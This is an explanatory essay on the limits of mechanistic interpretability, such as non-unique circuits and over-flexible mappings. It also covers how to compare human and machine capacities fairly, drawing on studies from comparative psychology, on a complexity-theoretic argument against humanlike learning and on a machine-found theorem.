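A network can represent more features than it has neurons, which researchers call *superposition*. For example, two neurons are enough for three features if feature A sets them to (1, 0), B to (−0.5, 0.87) and C to (−0.5, −0.87). A later unit can detect A by weighting the first neuron by 1 and the second by 0. The weighted sum is 1 for A and −0.5 for B or C, and the unit replaces the negative sum with zero. This works as long as the features rarely occur together. But the first neuron responds to all three features, so nobody can work out the mechanism by giving each neuron a single label.

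Superposition also makes it hard to tell which parts of a network produce a behaviour. A *circuit* is a set of parts and connections that is supposed to produce a particular behaviour. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that several circuits with little overlap can reproduce the same behaviour. A large network contains so many possible sets of parts that some very different sets add up to almost the same final scores. If the right answer scores well above the others, the small difference between these sets does not change the output.

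Parts can also do overlapping work. If either of two parts can supply the answer, removing one leaves the other to supply it, so neither seems to matter. A researcher could find both by starting with a damaged network and restoring one part at a time. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) explains that the opposite holds for parts that work in series, where removal finds all of them and restoration finds only the output. It also describes earlier work on the language model Llama 2 7B, in which several circuits supplied the answer at the same time.

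A probe may find information that the network never uses. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical language model with one added neuron. The neuron's activation is 1 if the subject of the sentence is feminine and −1 if it is masculine, but the neuron has no outgoing connections. A probe could read the subject's gender from this neuron perfectly, even though removing the neuron would not change any output.

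The circuit researchers find can also depend on the examples they use and the size of the components they study. According to *Certified Circuits* (2026), replacing the examples of a concept with equivalent ones can produce a substantially different circuit, and a circuit that fits the examples used to find it may fail on others. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports that circuits made of large components were consistent but hardly differed between unrelated tasks, while circuits made of single neurons were specific to a task but not consistent.

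### Thousands of explanations for one small network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested *identifiability*, which here means whether the evidence singles out one explanation, in networks small enough to check every possible circuit. Their main example had two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. They trained it to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one input is 1, and otherwise 0. A network can build XOR from simpler steps in many ways. One is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another is to check whether only the first input is 1 or only the second is.

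The researchers tried the two usual strategies for finding out which steps a network uses:

- **Circuit first.** They took each possible circuit, removed everything else, and checked whether it still computed XOR. They found 85 circuits that did so perfectly. They then looked for ways to read the neurons in each circuit as logical steps such as AND and OR, and found an average of 535.8 consistent readings per circuit, or 45,543 in total.
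- **Algorithm first.** They took two algorithms for XOR and searched for groups of neurons that matched the algorithms' intermediate steps, so that changing the neurons had the same effect as changing the steps. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

One circuit can have several interpretations. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0.1 when both inputs are 0, 0.5 when one of them is 1, and 0.9 when both are. A researcher who counts everything above 0.3 as "true" will conclude that the neuron computes OR, while one who sets the threshold at 0.7 will conclude that it computes AND. Both interpretations fit all the data about this neuron, but they lead to different accounts of what the later neurons do with its output.

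Méloux and colleagues then trained other small networks on various logical functions. As they increased the width of the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. None of the networks had exactly one explanation under the first strategy. They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 perfect circuits in its last few layers alone.

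These counts show that the usual standards are too weak to single out one explanation, not that the network computes XOR in 45,543 ways at once. The intact network performs one definite series of calculations. The circuit test measures what a few parts can do after the researcher removes the rest, and many sets of parts may each be able to do alone a job that they normally share. A wrong explanation can also fit XOR unusually easily, because XOR has only four input combinations. When Méloux and colleagues trained a network on several logical functions at once, the number of explanations fell, though the decline levelled off at about four functions.

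A language model has to handle far more varied inputs, so more of the false explanations should fail. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) gives this some support. It tested every subset within groups of neurons in language models from three families. Alternative circuits were common when a model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident, but nobody has shown that they disappear altogether.

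Choosing the simplest explanation, as scientists often do when several fit equally well, may still leave more than one account of a network's mechanism. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) points out that many incompatible circuits remain even after researchers select the smallest ones that reproduce the behaviour. In one of its examples, a symmetry of the network turns the two smallest explanations into each other, so simplicity gives no reason to prefer either.

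### When the mapping does the work

Researchers who start with an algorithm need a mapping between its variables and the network's activations. They can test the mapping by patching the value of one variable from one run into another and checking whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the mapping can be as complicated as one likes. They proved that any algorithm for a task can then be fitted perfectly to any network that does the task, under a few further assumptions:

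- The possible inputs form a list, which may be infinite.
- Every layer keeps all the information about the input.
- In every layer, some pattern of activations leads to each possible answer.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's steps.

Under these conditions, a complex enough mapping can compute the algorithm's answer from the information in a layer, then set the activations to a pattern that produces that answer. Similarly, an interpreter who knew the subject of an oral exam could give the examiner good answers whatever the pupil said.

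The experiments went further than the proof by including networks that could not do the task. One task was to complete sentences like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The proposed algorithm checks the order in which the names appear and uses it to choose between them. With a complicated mapping, this algorithm perfectly matched untrained Pythia language models of every size, whose weights were still random. The largest, with 410 million weights, began to master the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but the match was almost perfect throughout training.

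The same work also suggests a remedy, which is to test the mapping on new inputs. The mapping failed on sentences with names that the researchers had not used to fit it, although it should have worked if it had captured how the model handles names in general. Failure on new inputs is therefore a good warning sign, but success is not proof, because the complicated mappings did generalise to new sentences of the same kind in other tests.

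### One skull, two networks

Even when many explanations pass the usual tests, there may still be a fact about the mechanism to discover. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks that draw the same picture but have easily visible internal differences. Each network takes a point's position and its distance from the centre, and outputs the point's colour. Running the network on every point produces a whole image, in this case a skull.

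The first network came from Picbreeder, a website where users looked at 15 images at a time and chose which ones to breed. Software then made small random changes to the networks that produced the chosen images. The users had no fixed target and followed whatever looked interesting, and one line of images eventually led to the skull. Kumar and colleagues gave a second network the same layout but random starting weights and trained it in the usual way to reproduce the picture, and the two skulls look identical.

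Each neuron has an activation at every point, so the researchers could also draw each neuron's activations as an image. In the Picbreeder network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists. Different neurons correspond to the outline, eyes, nose and mouth, and the network contains only 24 distinct patterns. The trained network contains many more patterns and shows no symmetry until the output layer.

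The researchers then changed one weight at a time and redrew the picture. In the Picbreeder network, changing one weight altered the height of the mouth, and changing another made the skull wink. Most changes kept the skull symmetric, and those that didn't, such as the wink, still left it recognisable. In the trained network, changing any weight distorted the image in a meaningless way. Kumar and colleagues say the trained network has a *fractured entangled representation*. It is fractured because separate parts handle the two sides of the skull, although one part could serve both. It is entangled because a change meant for one feature also affects others.

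Kumar and colleagues tested whether the trained network is just as orderly as the Picbreeder network in combinations of neurons rather than single ones. They looked for the main combinations and also changed many weights at once in random directions. The trained network still looked disorderly, while the Picbreeder network still produced sensible variations.

This is an unusually clear example of equal performance with different mechanisms, because the picture covers every possible input. It doesn't contradict Yamins and Nayebi's proofs that networks that solve the same hard task must resemble each other, because those proofs concern networks without redundant units, and the trained network has many. Producing a single picture is also an easy task, which should allow many different solutions.

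It is less clear how far the result applies to language models. Kumar and colleagues point out that GPT-3 correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in all three trials, but got the same sum wrong every time with chickens, ducks and geese. They infer that it used different mechanisms for the two. But the animal words could also have disrupted a single mechanism, and GPT-4 did not make the mistake.

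Two follow-ups test whether the difference matters in practice. *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) proposes that an orderly network keeps its organisation during further training if the new examples fit it, while a fractured one nearly always forgets. If so, further training could help tell the two apart. *Are UFOs Real?* (2026) describes an extra training term that encourages regular patterns of activation. With this term, small transformers moved from memorised answers to a general solution in less than a tenth of the steps they needed with a standard method that keeps weights small.

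### Stricter tests

The simplest response to the problem of unrestricted mappings is to allow only linear ones, which use weighted sums of activations, and many researchers do this. In the experiment with the names, the match under a linear mapping improved roughly in step with the model's performance, as it should if the mapping wasn't doing the task by itself. But a linear mapping will miss anything the network represents in a more complicated way. Sutter and colleagues admit that they know of no principled way to decide how complex a mapping to allow.

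The later paper, *Parasite Features*, shows that even linear mappings can mislead. A mapping can combine one direction in the activations that distinguishes the inputs with another that affects the output, even though the network itself never connects the two. Sutter and colleagues demonstrated this with an absurd grammar rule in which masculine subjects take "is" and feminine subjects take "are". The language model Pythia 1B does not follow this rule, but they found a linear mapping through which changing the subject's gender changed the verb as the rule requires.

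Their second example is addition in Llama 3.1 8B, which gets more than 99 per cent of two-digit sums right. If the model carries as pupils do at school, researchers should be able to switch the carry off. The sum 27 + 64 needs a carry and 18 + 11 does not, so moving the "carry" value from the second sum into the first should change the answer from 91 to 81. The researchers found a mapping that produced such changes. If they had stopped there, they would have concluded that Llama uses the school method.

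The researchers then removed the two directions that the mapping used. Llama still got 98.8 per cent of the sums right, compared with 99.1 per cent before, so its accuracy hardly depended on them. They could also use the same carry signal to shift answers by amounts other than 10, although a real carry into the tens always adds 10. Both results are good evidence that the mapping had created the connection, but Llama might still represent a carry in some other form. The removal test is also imperfect, because language models can partly make up for missing parts.

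A good test should include interventions that ought to have no effect. *PLOT* (2026) scores interventions that should change a variable separately from those that should not. Earlier studies mixed the two. If most of the interventions in a test should have no effect, a method that has found nothing can still get a high score.

Researchers can also commit to a claim before they test it. He, Wu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Same behavior, different mechanism* for seven language models with 0.4 to 7.6 billion weights. A typical claim was that at most two *attention heads*, the parallel parts of an attention layer, carry the information needed for a task. To test it, the researchers replaced those heads' activations with ones from a different prompt and counted how often the model then gave that prompt's answer. Before they began, they wrote down each claim, the candidate heads, the required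 success rate and the expected number of interventions.

Of 223 claims, 220 passed the test, and every successful set of heads also met the required rate on a separate sample of prompts. The test is much stricter than the common practice of estimating a success rate from a batch of prompts and basing the claim on that estimate. With 100 prompts, that practice accepted claims 38 per cent of the time when they were false by half a percentage point.

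The tests also confirmed that equally accurate models can differ inside. Three models from one family recalled the capitals of countries with at least 99.9 per cent accuracy. The model with 1.5 billion weights needed two heads to reach a 90 per cent success rate, while the smaller and larger models each needed three. These results are convincing because the researchers replaced the output of whole heads, so the success could not have come from a complicated mapping. However, the results show only how many heads carry the information, not what steps the heads perform.

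### Can several descriptions be right?

Another reply is that it is a mistake to search for a single correct explanation. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) argues that a network need not have one true division into parts, because mechanisms have several levels and different purposes call for different descriptions. Méloux and colleagues give the example of classical mechanics, whose Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions posit different underlying quantities but make the same predictions. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) describes a more cautious view, that researchers can use features to predict and control a model without claiming that those features are the model's real concepts.

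This is sensible when the descriptions are compatible. The Clock and the Pizza, the two procedures for adding on a circle, may both be versions of a single, more abstract algorithm. But Llama's answer to a given sum can't both depend on a carry and not depend on one. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) cites research in which structurally different circuits carried out the same computation, but it found that its own circuits, which came from different reasonable choices of analysis, were not interchangeable.

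A description can predict a model's answers and still be wrong about the steps that produce them, so a useful description is also not enough for comparing the model with people.

### The human half of the comparison

Even if researchers established exactly how a language model adds, they would still need to know how people add to show that it uses the same mechanism. People add in different ways. Abacus champions do it differently from people who learned the school method, and a third person might work out 36 + 59 by adding 60 to 36 and taking away 1. Even for ordinary mental arithmetic, the role of a visual store is uncertain. Researchers who claim that a machine shares "the human mechanism" therefore have to specify which people they mean, and under what conditions.

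Potts's comparison with living things applies here too. If networks are easier to understand than brains, the human half of the comparison is the harder one. Neuroscientists record only some of a brain's neurons, and He and colleagues show how much this can hide even in a tiny system. They analysed networks of five units, each of which calculates a simple function but sometimes gets it wrong. If a unit is right with probability *p*, its fidelity is

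*a* = 2*p* − 1

When researchers record only three of the five units, the recordings depend only on the product of the two hidden units' fidelities, however long the recordings last. Hidden units that are right 90 and 70 per cent of the time have fidelities of 0.8 and 0.4, with a product of 0.32. Units that are right 82 and 75 per cent of the time have fidelities of 0.64 and 0.5, with the same product, so researchers can't tell the two pairs apart from the recordings. They could if they set one of the hidden units to a chosen value just once, which they can do easily in an artificial network but seldom in a person.

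They must also say at which of Marr's levels the machine and the person should match. The table compares Claude 3.5 Haiku's method for adding 36 and 59 with that of a person who adds in columns.

| Level | What to compare | Do they match? |
|---|---|---|
| Computation | The total for each pair of numbers | Yes, wherever both are right |
| Representation and algorithm | How they hold the numbers, and the steps they take | Only in part: both know the sums of single digits, but only the person carries |
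| Hardware | The physical parts | No: computer chips and brain cells |

The dispute is usually about the middle level, which can itself be described in more or less detail. Claude's method may resemble that of a person who estimates first and then corrects the last digit if we describe it as "combines a rough size with an exact last digit", but it probably doesn't resemble any person's method if we describe it feature by feature. A researcher who chooses the amount of detail after seeing the results can nearly always report a match, or a mismatch, much as an unrestricted mapping can fit nearly any algorithm to a network. Researchers should therefore state the level of comparison as part of the claim before testing it, along with the interventions that would count against it.

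## Can failure, or an unhuman method, show that a capacity is missing?

Researchers can credit a machine with a capacity it lacks, but they can also overlook one it has if they treat a failed test as proof that the capacity is missing, or dismiss a success because the machine used a method that people don't use. Psychologists who study animals and infants have long had to deal with misleading failures.

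*Object permanence* is the ability to keep track of objects out of sight. In one test of it, the experimenter hides a treat in a container, moves the container behind a screen, leaves the treat there and shows the dog that the container is empty. Dogs do poorly at finding the treat, and early researchers concluded that dogs lacked object permanence. But according to Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz (2025), in *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers*, the container distracted the dogs, which followed it instead of the treat. Later studies using several other measures suggest that dogs do have object permanence.

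Firestone gives a similar example with infants. Babies drop their favourite toys as if they didn't know that unsupported objects fall, but they may simply have poor control of their hands. When researchers showed infants objects resting on a surface and objects floating in the air, the infants stared longer at the floating ones, as if surprised.

A fairer test can also confirm that a capacity is missing. Chimpanzees that grow up around English speakers don't learn to speak, but possibly only because they have the wrong vocal tract. Researchers therefore raised a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, in a human family and taught him American Sign Language. Nim learned some words and short phrases, but far fewer words than children with similar experience, and he never mastered the grammar. His failure is better evidence that chimpanzees lack a capacity for language than their failure to speak is, though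 he was only one animal.

### Three conditions for a fair comparison

Firestone proposes three ways to make comparisons between people and machines similarly fair:

1. Give the machine the limits that people have.
2. Give people the limits that the machine has.
3. If the same test would be unfair to one side, give each side a version that suits it.

The first condition is relevant to networks that call a panda a gibbon after a change to the picture that no human can see. People may miss the change because the screen doesn't show it or their eyes don't detect it, so it never reaches the mind. Some changes are too small for an ordinary screen to display. Elsayed and colleagues put a model of the human retina in front of several networks and looked for changes that would still fool them. To make these networks call a cat a dog, the researchers had to add features that look doglike to people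 too, and people who saw the picture only briefly also took it for a dog. At least some of the difference between people and networks therefore came from the eye.

The second condition helps explain why networks confidently label patterns that look meaningless to people. One network labelled a picture of grey bars and swirls a crossword puzzle. It had to choose from a fixed list of labels, so it had no way to indicate that the picture looked a bit like a crossword but wasn't one. Zhou and Firestone showed people such pictures with a few of the same labels, such as "crossword puzzle", "bagel" and "starfish". People picked the network's label more often than chance. This is a low standard of agreement, but it shows that the network's answers were less arbitrary than they seemed.

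Firestone illustrates the third condition with small patches cut from photographs. People can recognise an aeroplane from a patch that shows the cockpit and a wheel, but they do much worse if the patch is slightly smaller. Networks' accuracy declined gradually on the same patches, and Ullman and colleagues concluded that people rely on distinct features in a way that networks do not. However, they had chosen the patches through experiments on people. When Funke and colleagues chose patches through experiments on a network, its accuracy dropped just as sharply. People and networks still needed different patches, so they use different features, but they don't differ in the way Ullman and colleagues suggested.

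Firestone also mentions networks that classify images by texture and so label a cat with elephant skin an elephant. Geirhos and colleagues retrained such networks on pictures in which only the shape identified the object, and they then classified by shape. This is weaker evidence of a hidden competence than the experiment with the patches, because retraining changes the network. It shows that networks of this design can learn to use shape, but it doesn't show that the original ones already could.

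Some differences between people and machines remain even under fair conditions. Kim and colleagues trained nine image networks to judge simple relations between shapes. The networks easily learned whether two shapes touched or one enclosed the other, but they did little or no better than chance at judging whether two shapes were the same, which people find trivial. Human limits can't explain this difference, since people did better, and neither can the choice of answers, since people and networks had the same two options. Firestone concludes that the difference is probably deep, which seems right for networks of that kind.

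### What gets in a language model's way

In *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf argue that when AI researchers distinguish performance from competence, they readily point out that a model can succeed without competence, but seldom that it can fail despite having it. They call this a sign of *anthropocentric bias*, which roughly means judging machines by human standards without good reason. They describe two forms of it. *Auxiliary oversight* is assuming that a failure always shows a lack of competence, overlooking other possible causes. *Mechanistic chauvinism* is assuming that a successful strategy can't be general if it differs from the human one.

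The wording of a prompt can cause a failure of the first kind. Hu and Frank tested whether language models are sensitive to grammar by using pairs such as "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied". They asked the models which sentence was better, and also compared the probabilities the models gave to each sentence. The models often did better on the second test. Answering the question takes more than sensitivity to grammar, because the model also has to judge the sentences and report its judgement as a 1 or a 2.

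People and models may also get different amounts of help. Lakretz and colleagues found that people did better than language models at matching verbs to their subjects in sentences with several nested clauses. But the people got instructions, practice and feedback, while the models got only the sentences. When Lampinen put a few worked examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences with more levels of nesting than the people had faced.

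The way a model receives numbers can cause errors in arithmetic. Voudouris and colleagues point out that a common number such as 100 or 99 may be a single token. This causes trouble with a sum like 100100100 + 999999. For example, a program that cuts numbers into groups of three digits from the left will cut 1234567 into 123, 456 and 7, and 89012 into 890 and 12, so the groups don't line up by place value. Models do much better at arithmetic when researchers reduce this problem. This problem could explain many of the cases where leading models lined up the digits wrongly in long additions, but it less obviously explains the mistaken carries between 9 and 10.

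A model may also need more computation. Millière and Rathkopf describe an experimental model that could process a problem repeatedly before answering. One problem involved somebody who put glow sticks in jars and had to buy larger jars because something was too big. The model favoured "jars" as the answer after a few rounds, but switched to the correct answer, "glow sticks", after more. Similarly, models that write out their reasoning often solve harder problems if they can write more before answering.

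Finally, one mechanism can interfere with another. In the small network that learned to add on a circle, memorised answers still worsened the results on new sums after the general procedure had formed.

These examples are convincing because the researchers removed a particular obstacle and performance improved. Without such a test, a defender could blame any failure on some unknown obstacle. The help must also not do the task for the subject. If a teacher prints the formula for the area of a parallelogram on the worksheet, more pupils will get full marks, but this doesn't show that they understood area all along.

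Extra reasoning may do more than remove an obstacle. Millière and Rathkopf cite theoretical work showing that transformers can't solve many step-by-step problems if they have to answer at once. One could therefore say that the model lacks the ability when it answers at once and has it when it can write out intermediate steps. Similarly, many people can multiply two four-digit numbers on paper but not in their heads, so whether we say they can do it depends on whether we allow them paper.

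### An inflated picture of people

A comparison can also be unfair because the human standard is too high. In *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligences*, the philosopher Buckner uses the term *anthropofabulation* for judging animals or machines against an exaggerated idea of what people can do. People tend to think of their own reasoning as rational, open to introspection and independent of their surroundings, although much psychological research suggests otherwise, so they may not notice how much help human participants get. In some comparisons with chimpanzees, for example, the children sat in the lap of someone they knew, while the chimpanzees faced strangers from behind a plastic screen.

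Buckner applies this to the complaint that networks need far more examples than people. Human vision takes in roughly 10 to 12 images a second, so an infant who plays with a new toy for ten minutes gets at least 6,000 views of it from different angles. The brain may also replay the experience many times during sleep. Buckner therefore suggests counting the ten minutes as tens of thousands of examples rather than as one.

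This correction is useful, but it does not remove the difference. Successive views of one toy are much more alike than photographs of different toys, so a network might not learn as much from them. AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, had played more than 100 million games against itself. Lee could not have played more than 50,000 in his life, so each of his games would have to count as 2,000 to match that total.

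Buckner makes a similar point about explanations. People's decisions are opaque, even to themselves, yet critics object that nobody can see how a network reaches its decisions. Firestone notes that a small child would almost certainly get a low score for behaviour on Brain-Score, despite having a human brain. To find out whether a machine falls short of people, researchers have to test real people, including some who do badly.

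### Is the method part of the capacity?

Even with a fair test and a realistic human standard, people can disagree about whether a machine that succeeds by an unhuman method has the capacity being tested. On one view, a capacity is defined by what a system can reliably do across a wide range of conditions, whatever the mechanism. On the other, a capacity is partly defined by how it works, so a system with the wrong mechanism lacks it however well the system performs.

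*Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) treats a capacity as a problem that many algorithms can solve. For example, a brain, a computer or a system of water pipes could put a list in order by any of several methods, and all of them would be sorting.

Memory is a better example for the second view. Someone who repeats a conversation accurately from a diary doesn't remember it, even if the diary is always at hand and never wrong. Ned Block similarly argued that a machine that looks up every reply in a table isn't intelligent. This view need not favour humans, since Block called his imaginary Martians intelligent.

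Millière and Rathkopf are closer to the first view, but they also consider the mechanism. They say that a model that learned a general method of addition would be competent at addition even if people use a different method. One that relied on a huge table of stored sums would not be, because it couldn't handle new sums. They judge competence by how general and flexible the model's computations are. They recommend starting with human abilities as a guide to what to look for, without making them a requirement.

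They also argue that if a capacity were defined partly by its physical form in humans, no computer could ever have it and experiments would be irrelevant. This is a good argument against definitions that require brain cells, but a weaker one against definitions that require a certain kind of algorithm or representation, because researchers can investigate whether a machine has that. Voudouris and colleagues defend the idea that cognition can arise in systems with very different structures, but they also require the parts to be arranged in the right way. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how abstractly to describe the right arrangement.

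### The wall-follower again

On either view, a walker who gets out of a corn maze by keeping a hand on the wall has not shown a capacity for spatial navigation. On the first view, this is because the method fails when the goal is in a courtyard with a detached wall, or when the task is to take the shortest route. On the second, it is because the method uses no knowledge of how places connect. The walker does have a narrower capacity to get out of any maze of the right type, and it would be wrong to deny this just because most people would try to remember the way.

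The views disagree only about a walker who succeeds everywhere without such knowledge. Such a walker might use a table that gives the next step for every position and goal. In a maze of 100 cells, the table needs 100 × 99 = 9,900 entries. If straw bales can block any combination of 120 passages, it needs a separate set of entries for each combination, or about 10<sup>40</sup> entries in total. No walker could carry a table that large, so a real walker who copes with every blockage must work out the route from something more compact, such as a map. Tests under enough different conditions therefore also restrict the mechanism in practice, though they don't show whether the walker searches the map forwards or backwards.

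### A new theorem from a machine

Recent results in mathematics are a harder test, because the machine did something no person had managed. In six papers dated 4 December 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, as GeekRadar reported in *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026). According to the conjecture, any space that matches the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously also matches it smoothly. The model constructed "exotic" spheres for which this is false. The main result has a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

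On the first view, this is excellent evidence that the model can do mathematical research. It can't have remembered the answer, since nobody knew it. The proof checker can't have given it clues, as Clever Hans's questioners did, because a checker can only accept or reject a step, and a flawed proof would still fail. A blind search through all possible proofs is as unrealistic as the walker's table, so something must have guided the model towards promising ideas.

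One theorem does not establish a broad capacity, but there are other results. *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026) mentions that OpenAI released hundreds of AI-generated results in October 2026, which is good evidence of range. Judging the model's reliability would also require knowing how many problems it tried and failed to solve. For some results, the capacity may belong partly to people. Google DeepMind's agents proved a case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture in number theory with guidance from the mathematician Carlo Pagano, according to Radar Digital's *DeepMind says it has proven a case of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (2026).

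On the second view, the proof leaves more open. Someone might say that a mathematician also understands why a theorem is true. Part of this understanding can be tested, for example by asking the model to explain the central idea, say which assumptions it depends on, or use it on a related problem. A model that did all this well still might not have thought about the problem as a human mathematician does. A proof can't settle that, because it shows why a result holds, not how it was found. But an unhuman method is not a good reason to deny that the model can do mathematics, since mathematicians don't reject a colleague's proof just because the idea came in an unusual way.

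Failures on easier problems wouldn't invalidate the result about exotic spheres either. If the same model miscounted the objects in a picture, this would show that its abilities don't occur together as a person's do.

### A proof that machines can't learn to be like people?

Van Rooij and colleagues argue on mathematical grounds that training a system on examples of human behaviour cannot, in any realistic amount of time, produce one that behaves even roughly like people. Their argument doesn't require the machine to use the human method.

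They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who can draw as many examples as she likes from a distribution *D*. Each example pairs a situation *s* with something a person might do in it. The engineer also has a limit *K* on the length of the program she can store. Her problem, which they call AI-by-Learning, is to find a program *A* no longer than *K* that, with probability at least *δ*(*n*), satisfies

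Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *B<sub>s</sub>*] ≥ |*B<sub>s</sub>*| / |*B*| + *ε*(*n*)

Here *n* is the number of bits needed to describe a situation, *B* is the set of all possible behaviours and *B<sub>s</sub>* is the set of humanlike ones in situation *s*. The fraction is the success rate of a program that picks behaviours at random. The margins *δ* and *ε* can be small, as long as they don't shrink faster than 1/*n<sup>d</sup>* for some fixed *d*. Suppose 10 of 1,000 possible behaviours are humanlike, so a random program would be right 1 per cent of the time. If *n* is 100 and *ε* is 1/*n*<sup>2</sup>, a program that is right 1.01 per cent of the time is good enough.

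Van Rooij and colleagues make the other conditions generous too. They assume that human cognition is a form of computation, that a suitable program exists and that the data contain no errors. Dr Ingenia can use any machine learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. The programs only have to come from a class at least as expressive as simple neural networks or logical circuits.

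The proof uses another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance, that Hirahara had shown to be *NP-hard*. Computer scientists widely believe, but have not proved, that no method can solve NP-hard problems in a time that grows only as a fixed power of their size. In Perfect-vs-Chance, one receives examples that pair a string of bits with a 0 or a 1. Either some short, fast program predicts the 0 or 1 perfectly, or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. The problem is to find out which. Suppose Dr Ingenia had a fast method for AI-by-Learning. She could then proceed as follows:

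1. Treat the strings as situations and the 0s and 1s as behaviours, and use her method to learn a program from the examples.
2. Test the program on new examples. Repeat both steps several times and keep the best program.
3. If the best program does noticeably better than a coin toss, answer that a perfect program exists. Otherwise, answer that none does.

This would be a fast solution to a problem that is supposed to have none, so a fast method for AI-by-Learning can't exist. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades will be a "decoy", which may look human but will behave differently from people in an enormous number of situations. They extend this conclusion to separate capacities such as language, reasoning and problem-solving.

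### The objection to the proof

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, points out that *D* changes meaning. In the description of the problem, it is the distribution of human behaviour, but in the first step of the proof it can be any distribution that a computer can sample from quickly. A method that learns human behaviour need not work on all of those. The proof therefore shows that no fast method can learn every such distribution, but not that human behaviour is one of the hard ones. Similarly, children can learn English from examples even though nobody could learn every conceivable secret code that way.

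Guerzhoy also shows that the argument would rule out tasks machines can already learn. Replacing "human behaviour" with "the labels of the photographs in ImageNet" leaves the mathematics unchanged and leads to the conclusion that no machine can learn to classify those photographs, though neural networks have done so since 2012. The argument would even rule out learning to tell bright images from dark ones.

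A defender could reply that *D* is not completely arbitrary, since a computer must be able to sample from it quickly. Guerzhoy reports that van Rooij has stressed this restriction. But the restriction still allows the output of a cryptographic function, which programmers design to be unpredictable, and nobody has shown that ordinary human behaviour is unpredictable in this way. Human chess moves, for example, at least follow the rules of chess.

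One might also reply that people can carry out any algorithm, including a cryptographic one, so some of their behaviour must be just as hard to learn. Guerzhoy answers that people have limited memory and would need pen and paper. The algorithm may become easier to learn if the examples include what people write down, but without those notes the task may be impossible for an uninteresting reason, like predicting messages in a code whose key is secret.

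A successful proof would also have to take into account a learner's *inductive bias*, its built-in tendency to find some patterns more easily than others. Networks for images learn quickly partly because their design suits images. Children presumably have a bias that suits human behaviour, since they learn to behave like the people around them from a limited number of examples. This suggests that human behaviour is not too disorderly to learn, though it doesn't show that engineers can find a similar bias.

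Van Rooij and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply, though van Rooij and Guest relied on the theorem again in their 2026 article. Guerzhoy's objection seems decisive against the forecast about AI, but not against the theorem as a result about learning in general. Guerzhoy does not claim to have proved that machines can learn human behaviour.

Even a sound version of the theorem would not show that machines lack particular capacities, because it sets a standard of humanlike behaviour. A program that proves theorems no person has proved could fail that standard by outperforming people. The exotic spheres therefore don't refute the theorem, but they do count against using it to deny that machines can solve hard problems.

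### When the mechanism matters

The mechanism matters most in practice when somebody has to predict how a system will behave in untested conditions. A system that failed 1 per cent of the time would have only about a 5 per cent chance of passing 300 tests in a row (0.99<sup>300</sup> ≈ 0.05), so a system that passes them all probably has a lower failure rate. But this calculation applies only to cases like the ones tested. The network that gave nearly perfect directions round Manhattan produced many impossible routes when it had to handle a few random detours.

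Someone who knows the mechanism can sometimes predict such failures without a test. For example, the formula for the Pizza method of adding on a circle shows that a network with a single circle will have trouble adding numbers that lie opposite each other on it. Someone who knows that a walker is following the wall can tell from a plan of the maze whether the walker will reach the picnic table.

People need such predictions less when they can check each result. A mathematician can rely on a proof that Lean has checked without knowing how the model found it or whether the model will solve the next problem. A doctor who asks a model about a patient unlike any in its tests may have no quick way to check the answer, so it matters a great deal whether the model's method still works for that patient.
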